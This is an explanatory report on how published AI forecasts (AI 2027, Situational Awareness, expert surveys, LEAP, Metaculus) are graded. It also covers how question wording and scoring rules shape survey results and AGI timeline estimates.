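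People make the same choice when they divide a text into predictions, so others need to see how they did it. Arb put its full scoring sheet online, with the original wording of each prediction and notes on how it was resolved, and offered $5 for every cell a reader could show was wrong.

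## Scorecards of published AI forecasts

The old forecasts covered all kinds of technology, and graders usually scored them decades after publication. AI forecasters now get a grade within a year or two, and often grade themselves. Grading rules differ so much that a prediction that comes true a few months late can be marked wrong on one scorecard and three-quarters right on another.

### The first collections

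*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong (not the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong), analysed 257 AI predictions that the Singularity Institute, an American AI safety group, had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala couldn't just count successes, because most of the predicted dates still lay in the future. Instead, they checked whether the experts' dates were fairly close together and different from non-experts' guesses, as they should have been if the experts knew something. But the experts' dates varied widely and looked much like those of non-experts and older predictions that had already failed. In both groups, the most common answer put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular suspicion that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before the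 end of their own lives, and found no support for it.

If people in every decade say advanced AI is "about 20 years" away, most of them are wrong. That is a reason to distrust such predictions, but it doesn't make the latest one false. Someone who said "20 years" in 2012 was predicting 2032, and may have had better reasons than someone who said it in 1970.

Two years later they published *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions* with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They sorted predictions by type (timelines and outcomes, scenarios, plans, and claims about issues or about prediction itself) and by method (causal models, other models, comparison with similar past cases, philosophical argument, and expert or non-expert judgement). They then examined five famous cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers expected ten scientists to make a significant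 advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. The organisers were the best experts available, but they were far too confident. The three researchers concluded that models had generally done better than expert judgement, and that nearly everybody should have expressed more uncertainty.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, later cleaned and reanalysed the 2012 data. A statement such as "we won't have it before 2030" doesn't give a median, so the group recorded, where it could, the last year in which the speaker thought AI less likely than not and the first year in which they thought it more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037, respectively. AI Impacts also divided the experts into narrower categories and found that AGI researchers expected AGI sooner than other AI researchers did. People who made public statements gave earlier dates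 than comparable people who answered surveys. Published predictions are therefore a poor sample of expert opinion, because experts who expect AI soon have more reason to publish.

### Calculating the pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains numbers for particular months, so its writers could compare it with events much sooner. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a pace, which measures how fast the world is moving relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast.

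OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. When *AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025, investors valued the company at $300 billion. In the scenario the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached it in early October. The pace is the ratio of the two waiting times:

pace = time until the level in the scenario / time until the level in reality

There are 80 days from 3 April to about 22 June and 182 days from 3 April to 2 October, so the pace is 80/182, or 44 per cent. Lifland later quoted the same figure for valuation in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. But the scenario gives only a month, so the pace could be anywhere from 32 per cent (using 1 June) to 48 per cent (using 30 June).

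If AI hasn't yet reached the predicted level, a grader can't compare the predicted and actual waiting times, but can measure how much of the predicted progress has occurred. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 per cent, so AI made 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19 per cent of the progress. But 72 per cent was roughly the score of o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. The best model on the market, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 62 per cent in a single attempt. Measured from there, AI made 12.5 of 23 points, or 54 per cent of the progress. These percentages are not Lifland and Kokotajlo's own, but any grader of this prediction has to choose a starting point, and starting from 62 instead of 72 per cent nearly triples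 the result.

The prediction for the length of coding task that AI can complete has a similar problem. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this "time horizon" in the hours a skilled person would need. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind *AI 2027*. However, the forecasting team's original graph contained an error and showed a faster curve, and the horizon was growing at 0.66 times that curve's pace. A strict grader would use the faster curve because readers saw it in 2025, while somebody testing the model would use the central trajectory.

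### From 15 predictions to one grade

Lifland and Kokotajlo's main finding was that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They got between 58 and 66 per cent by combining the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combining the categories. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75 per cent and the median was 84 per cent.

The difference comes largely from compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and most of those were close to on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred scoring by category because they didn't want compute to make up nearly half the grade. In their view, the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, and a grader can track capability directly. This is a good reason, and they used the less flattering number as their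 headline result. But they gave the reason along with the results, and the weights would have been more convincing if they had been chosen in April 2025.

The choice matters because they used the grade to forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | AI automates coding | Superintelligence |
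| --- | --- | --- |
| 58% (lowest category figure) | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% (headline) | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% (mean of predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median of predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The 65 per cent row agrees with the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo first gave. They then moved those dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected training compute and the research workforce to grow more slowly. The date of superintelligence differs by a year and a half between the top and bottom rows, although the 15 outcomes are the same.

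The pace for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software, was only 17 per cent, much lower than for the other categories. Second Thoughts first reported this as uplift reaching 17 per cent of the predicted level. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that this misread the figure, and that it would also be wrong to say progress had been 17 per cent as fast as expected. Lifland wrote there that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would make it 83 per cent, a result that would hardly need explaining.

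In an invented example, forecasters believe in April that AI speeds up research by 30 per cent, and predict 50 per cent by December. They later learn that the true figure in April was 10 per cent, and they estimate 30 per cent for December. AI has gained the 20 points they predicted, but if they compare December's figure with their original belief about April, it seems to have gained nothing. Lifland and Kokotajlo similarly lowered their starting estimate after a METR experiment found that experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The low grade therefore comes mostly from misjudging AI's effect at the start, and only partly from misjudging how fast it would change.

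In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that with more data the pace looked more like 75 per cent. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Part of the change was real, because valuations and revenue had risen quickly. But the group had also made what it called minor changes, removing the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Dropping old items is reasonable for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it means the February and August grades no longer measure the same thing.

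Even a pace of 65 per cent isn't clearly a bad result. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four-fifths of the futures he considered possible. By then Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028. Taking the middle of each year, that is 39 months after publication instead of 27, or 69 per cent of the scenario's pace (27/39). If events have so far moved at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, that is roughly what Kokotajlo expected.

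### Self-grading and predictions without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo commented on the rest of the scenario passage by passage and judged most of it to be on track. One prediction was that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but that few people would use them. They marked this correct because OpenAI's launch page for ChatGPT agent showed it booking a trip, and the product struggled to attract users. Another prediction was that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. This wasn't especially common, but they thought the "spirit" of the prediction was right.

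Grading a prediction by its spirit requires guessing what the forecasters meant. They know this best, but they also benefit from a generous interpretation. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several weak points in their own predictions. They noted that one long passage on how companies train models deserved little credit because it was already true when they published it. They had also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimated the actual lead at two months or less.

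Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised further objections. One asked how anybody could grade the size of the lead when different companies were ahead at different things. Another asked why the late-2025 predictions about Agent-1, a fictional model that can complete tasks of between a week and a month on the project's own graph, counted as mostly correct when no such model existed. A third objected to the grade on biological weapons because OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards partly as a precaution, which is weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability.

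The August regrading was less favourable to the story. *AI 2027* has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritising compute in mid-2026. The group called this part "more of a miss", since it had seen no sign of either. It said its largest numerical error was a prediction about how much the public would care about AI, and wondered whether it should have picked a different measure, because AI seemed much more prominent even though the survey result hadn't changed. That may be true, but forecasters are more likely to doubt a measure after scoring badly on it, and the group had chosen the survey itself.

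Outside graders weren't stricter. In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* called the predictions for mid-2025 substantially vindicated and estimated that events were running about a month behind them. Because the predictions were only a few months old, a month's delay is closer to the 65 per cent pace than it sounds. If an event was due four months after publication and arrived in five, the pace was 4/5, or 80 per cent. At the same pace, an event due after 24 months would arrive six months late.

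The assessment from the forecasting company FutureSearch is more informative because its forecasters had less reason to flatter *AI 2027*. They had studied the models behind it and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality and that he was updating his own forecasts.

Another way to reduce the grader's influence is to extract every checkable claim. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions, compared with Lifland and Kokotajlo's 15 numerical ones, and invites readers to report wrongly extracted claims and overly generous grades. But the grader still has to choose how to weight the claims, since otherwise a remark about an advertisement may count as much as one about the automation of research.

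### Two verdicts on Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the American government would end up running an AGI project. *How did Leo do?*, by Jamie Harris, reviewed the essay's predictions in March 2026. A reader of that review then built a live scorecard of the essay's main claims.

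The scorecard has four verdicts. At the two-year mark in June 2026 its builder graded eight claims:

| Verdict | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| On track | AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26; effective compute grows as predicted; investment heads towards a trillion dollars |
| Wrong | Open-source AI fades, and secret algorithms give America a lasting lead |
| Open | AGI by 2027; a government AGI project by 2027–28 |
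| Pending | An intelligence explosion in 2027–29; superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s |

The "Open" and "Pending" verdicts keep a forecast from being marked wrong before its date, which a simple count of hits and misses can't do. The builder also stated in advance what would change the verdicts on Aschenbrenner's predictions, so readers can check the grading against a rule. The claim about open-source AI would return to "Open" if the gap between free models and the best private ones, which stood at three to six months, grew past about 18 months for two generations in a row.

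The same verdict depends heavily on how the forecast is read. A commenter argued that the free models were still well behind and that investors plainly believed private companies had an advantage. Aschenbrenner was right if the forecast is read narrowly, to mean that the very best models would stay private. The builder chose the reading that a careful person would have taken from the essay in 2024, and pointed out that the essay's policy advice depends on the broader claim. Choosing such a reading is a sensible rule for vague forecasts, though two careful readers may still disagree.

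A forecast can be rated "on track" even when individual models fall far from the trend. For effective compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, the scorecard's builder relied on an earlier audit. That audit found the predicted growth rate roughly supported, with single models up to half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) above or below the trend. Aschenbrenner predicted that hardware would add that much each year, so a single model could be off by a year of predicted hardware growth without changing the rating.

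Harris picked a different claim as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had projected AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous figure Harris could find in March was $60 billion. Harris softened the wording after a commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with several months left, wasn't so bad. The live scorecard gave no verdict on revenue, although its builder said openly that it was behind. The two graders therefore disagreed about the essay's worst prediction, and one left the other's choice out of the count. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, which would meet Aschenbrenner's projection if he meant the whole industry but not if he meant a single company.

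### Epoch's review of forecasts for 2025

The graders of *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* had to turn prose into questions. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, avoided this by writing the questions first. In its survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

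They could also give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
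| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The average of the last column is 77 per cent, which is close to calibrated. But the forecasters all predicted the same seven outcomes, so one surprise, such as the growth in revenue, made many of them wrong at once.

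The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date; the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that in a year, the fastest growth that many respondents assumed, would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew nearly fivefold.

Some of the outcomes in the table are less certain than they appear. Epoch first reported 66.3 per cent for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6, which raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to about 13. The share of forecasters' ranges that contained the OSWorld result is probably still based on the old figure. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and an untested model may have done better.

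The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. The median probabilities were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 for autonomy and 30 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings went up. These give a Brier score of

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than saying 50 per cent each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, had a median of 40 per cent. OpenAI removed that category from its framework, so Epoch left the question unresolved. Had the rating gone up, the score over all four would have been 0.28, and had it stayed the same, 0.23. Whether the group beat a coin therefore depends on a question that OpenAI made impossible to answer.

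### Todd and the expert panel

In October 2026 Todd compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with about 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and he thought they were only slightly so.

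His evidence for that last point is weaker than it sounds. He writes that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. In Lifland and Kokotajlo's terms, that is a pace of 33 to 100 per cent, and the bottom of that range is far below the grade that *AI 2027* received.

Many of Todd's numbers come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he forecast a best score of 23 per cent by the end of 2026, well above the average for the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public. AI had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath he forecast 32 per cent for the end of 2026 and 97 per cent for 2030, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time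 horizon at 80 per cent success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

The Forecasting Research Institute likewise wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its own panel was substantially underestimating progress.

Grading December forecasts in October will turn up more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters err equally in both directions, because a best score can rise but not fall. A forecast can be shown to be too low at any time, but not too high until December has passed. The one forecast Todd suspects was too high, his own estimate of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026, had not yet come due. This bias can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, and it doesn't affect questions that had already closed. For example, most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work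 tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent.

By Todd's count, three of his forecasts fell within his stated ranges and two were far too slow. He gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve for benchmark scores. When a score is low, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent may represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. These explanations are more useful to a reader than the count, because other forecasters can check for the same mistakes.

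Todd did worst at forecasting progress in mathematics, as did nearly everyone. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. If mathematicians confirm it, which may take years, Todd's Brier score on that question will be (1 − 0.07)² ≈ 0.86.

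### Hits, partials and misses

The State of AI Report has graded its own predictions every year since 2019, longer than any of the other scorecards here. A prediction counts as a hit only if it meets every condition in its wording. It counts as a partial if it was right in direction but failed one condition, such as the size of a deal or the company involved. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses.

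The grade for the year depends almost entirely on the partials:

| Credit for a partial | 2025 predictions | Predictions from 2018–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 53% |
| Half | 45% | 59% |
| Full | 70% | 66% |

The year 2025 was the worst in the history of Benaich's report if partly correct forecasts get no credit, but slightly better than the earlier average if they get full credit. His team publishes both 2025 scores and warns readers to be suspicious of partial credit, because the forecasters award it to themselves.

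The rule also penalises predictions that come true late. In 2023 the team predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It recorded a miss, though somebody spent that much soon afterwards. If an event predicted for month 12 happens in month 16, this scorecard records a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo's records a pace of 75 per cent.

### Choices that move the grade

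The rules of the five scorecards differ in most respects:

| Forecasts | Grader | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027* | Lifland and Kokotajlo, on their own work | Predicted time divided by actual time | About 65%, then about 75% |
| *Situational Awareness* | An outside reader | Four verdicts, with conditions for changing them | 3 on track, 1 wrong, 2 open, 2 pending |
| Survey for 2025 | Epoch AI, with the organisers | Median forecast against outcome | Close on most benchmarks; revenue half the true figure |
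| LEAP and others | Todd, partly on his own work | Direction of error; whether his range held the outcome | 3 inside his ranges, 2 too slow |
| State of AI Report, 2025 | The team behind the report | Every condition for a hit | 2 hits, 5 partials, 3 misses |

The choice of proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the forecaster cares about, affects nearly all of these scorecards. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard supports the claim "outpaces college graduates" mainly with benchmark scores, but a model can pass a test without producing acceptable work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that software project maintainers who reviewed AI solutions that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified would have rejected many of them. METR adds that the comparison with human programmers isn't equal, since the models had one attempt and people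 usually revise their work after feedback. It advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

Flaws found in a benchmark after a forecast can make the forecast harder to judge. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, which it had picked because models often failed them. At least 59 per cent of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch had earlier thought that faults affected only 5 to 10 per cent of the benchmark's problems. A model that solved all 500 correctly could therefore have scored as little as 84 per cent. *AI 2027* predicted 85 per cent and the survey's median respondent predicted 88, so both predictions may have been higher than a model could score through correct solutions alone. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which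 raises scores. Because these flaws push scores in opposite directions, "surprisingly slow" is a shaky verdict on *AI 2027*'s prediction.

Epoch similarly repaired FrontierMath, releasing a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems. Forecasts from 2025 were about the old version, so the corrections affect any comparison with scores on the new one. The benchmark also has a ceiling. Once AI solves nearly every problem, later scores no longer help distinguish a forecaster who expected 97 per cent in 2027 from one who expected it in 2030, and the two can be compared only by the date AI reached that score.

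The cut-off date can also affect a scorecard's grades. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a cut-off of the end of 2025, which excluded two strong models released shortly before they published. Kokotajlo's team didn't think including them would have changed much. But a few months later, in the discussion on Second Thoughts, Lifland put valuation about on trend, up from a pace of 44 per cent. Valuations jump when a company raises money, so a grade given the week before a funding round can differ greatly from one given the week after.

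Forecasters can settle some of these choices in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* set an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and 20 per cent for each harder one. If these probabilities are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. But it still left much of the scoring to Fable and Sol, two AI models whose abilities the predictions were partly about.

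### Where the scorecards agree

The graders used different rules but reached roughly the same conclusion. AI has progressed more slowly overall than in the *AI 2027* scenario, but faster on benchmarks and revenue than most members of expert and public panels expected. Revenue is an exception to the first finding, because it has exceeded even the *AI 2027* figure. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

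Several graders also found that forecasters predict the technology better than they predict how people respond to it. In the State of AI Report's record up to 2024, predictions about industry scored 75 per cent and those about geopolitics and investment scored 38 per cent, with half credit for partly correct predictions. *AI 2027* did well on coding and badly on China and public attention. Epoch's respondents overestimated how much Americans would worry about technology. Revenue doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since it depends on how people respond and nearly everybody underestimated it.

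The five scorecards are not independent of one another. Lifland helped to grade *AI 2027* and advised on Epoch's review, which his organisation co-wrote. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's regrading as evidence that *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. All the graders also look at the same two years, the same few companies and many of the same benchmarks. If progress slowed sharply in 2027, several of the favourable grades would fall together.

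Accuracy over one year also reveals little about who is right about AGI. In Epoch's review, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later, but the difference was well within chance. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Second Thoughts argued that the rival views of AI's future hardly differ in their predictions until AI is close to AGI. Lifland disagreed, and expects careful observers to find a good deal of evidence before then. But he and Kokotajlo had guessed in February that, even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be confident whether the takeoff in their scenario was about to begin.

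## What surveys and elicitation studies show about wording and usefulness

One-year scorecards can't show when AGI will arrive, so many people turn to surveys that ask experts for a date or a probability. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and even a careful answer to a well-worded question may not help anyone make a decision.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

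Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions included an instruction to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

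| | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by (2023 survey) | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by (2022 survey) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance by (2023 survey) | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by (2024 survey) | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. It should come no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every occupation.

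Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when asked about "occupations" but not "tasks", or assumed that employers would actually have to adopt the machines.

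Some readers have made that last mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told people to ignore deployment. Language models drafted most of the report and the researchers checked it. In *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an online discussion of the two terms, a commenter also explained the order of the dates by saying that adoption follows feasibility. Some of the people who answered the survey probably misread the question in the same way.

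The answer format also mattered. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Their well-known estimate of 2047 therefore combines dates of roughly 2040 and 2057. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts also have to make judgement calls when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

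AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the newest round of its survey. The group collected the answers in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

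The gap between the two questions shrank to 56 years. A change between rounds is more informative than either date, since any misunderstanding of the wording probably affects every round in a similar way. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, which is good evidence that AI researchers' expectations have shifted, but it isn't a basis for choosing which date to plan for.

### Percentages, odds and examples

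The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public, in surveys it ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It first asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" and saw ten example probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

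| Median answer | As a percentage | As 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both ratios are nearly six orders of magnitude. People who answer in percentages tend to pick whole numbers, and even 1 per cent is 150,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million. People who have just read the odds of a lightning strike or of a newborn becoming president may also feel that extinction has similar odds. The institute changed the format and the examples together, so the result can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could separate the two by giving other groups percentages with examples of rare events, and odds with examples of common ones.

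The experiment shows that most of these people had no stable probability in mind, but it doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

Experts may be less sensitive to wording. One employee of the institute, giving a personal view, guessed that the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, because the experts had mostly thought about the subject beforehand and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey methods offers some evidence that researchers' answers change little with wording. AI researchers answered four differently worded questions about extinction or comparably bad outcomes, and the medians were 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. But all four questions asked for percentages, so the results don't show whether the same researchers would give different answers in odds.

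Because respondents favour round numbers, these medians can also jump when only a few answers change. Portfolio reports that the median chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent human disempowerment rose to 10 per cent in the 2024 survey, from 5 per cent a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave an answer of 10 per cent or more. If two in every hundred had answered 5 instead of 10, the pooled median would have dropped below 10. The mean, 18 per cent, is less sensitive to such small changes but more sensitive to a few very high answers.

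In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk in answer to an open question about their main concern. This is compatible with the other result, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and still worry more from day to day about fraud or fake news. But a journalist could use one survey to report that AI researchers are frightened of extinction and the other to report that they hardly think about it.

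### When a percentage isn't a probability

Readers can also mistake what a percentage refers to. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. One question gave three scenarios for AI in 2030, the fastest called "rapid". Nobody can measure directly which scenario has come true, so the organisers asked experts to predict what percentage of panellists would later choose each one as the one that had come true. The average expert expected 23 per cent to choose the rapid scenario.

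The organisers at first reported this as an ordinary probability. After criticism from a blogger called titotal, they reworded both the report and the announcement, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can differ a lot. Take an expert who gives the rapid scenario a 10 per cent chance. She expects 70 per cent of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15 per cent to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The share she should predict is

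0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.205

or about 20 per cent, twice her probability for the scenario itself. An expert who was certain that the rapid scenario would happen could also answer less than 100 per cent, if she expected some colleagues to miss it.

### Two dates for AGI

LEAP's AGI question also depends on a vote, while the forecasting platform Metaculus uses fixed tests. The LEAP medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), and the Metaculus medians come from its list of AGI questions in July 2026.

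| | LEAP | Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Metaculus, "first general AI system" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI must do | Beat an expert in the top tenth of the field at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost (in Lee's summary) | Pass a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn a particular video game | Pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car |
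| Who decides | A majority of the panel | Metaculus, from written criteria | Metaculus, from written criteria |
| Who forecasts | Invited experts | About 1,800 users | About 1,900 users |
| Median | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

(In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.)

It would be misleading to report that experts expect AGI 18 years later than Metaculus users do, because LEAP's 2050, unlike the Metaculus dates, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gives that only an 80 per cent chance. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. That expert's unconditional median would be later than 2050, at the date when the conditional probability reached 0.5/0.8 = 62.5 per cent.

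Each definition is also stricter than the other in one respect. Metaculus's harder question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, while LEAP excludes physical work. But LEAP requires AI to beat leading professionals at most of what they do, which is far harder than doing well on Metaculus's set of exam questions. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median of 2047, close to the experts' 2050. This suggests that the definition and condition explain more of the gap than the difference between experts and generalists does, though LEAP's superforecasters may also differ from Metaculus users. Testing this would require giving the same people both questions.

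### The case against strict definitions

Metaculus's criteria come much closer than LEAP's to passing Howard's clarity test, but few people care whether AI can assemble a model car. The task is a proxy for general ability, and companies could meet the criteria with a system that still can't do a job reliably. A system could also be dangerous without meeting them. A commenter on a post about the 2023 AI Impacts survey objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone had observed either high-level machine intelligence or full automation of labour. On this view, forecasts of either event reveal little about how close the danger is.

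Strict definitions can also narrow the discussion. The question writer must decide whether AGI needs a body, whether it must be cheap, and whether it arrives when a laboratory first switches it on or when businesses use it. These are some of the most interesting disagreements about AGI, and forecasters can no longer express them once the question writer has settled them. A loose question lets more people take part and may start a better argument about what "AGI" should mean.

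That is a reasonable defence of using loose questions to start a conversation, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to combine the answers. If 20 people give dates for 20 different events, the average isn't a forecast of any of them.

Some critics would drop the word and ask about effects instead, such as when the world economy will first grow by 30 per cent in a year. Statisticians could measure this, and it is close to what many people care about. But the answer would come too late for someone deciding on safety measures, because the dangerous systems would presumably exist before the growth figures did.

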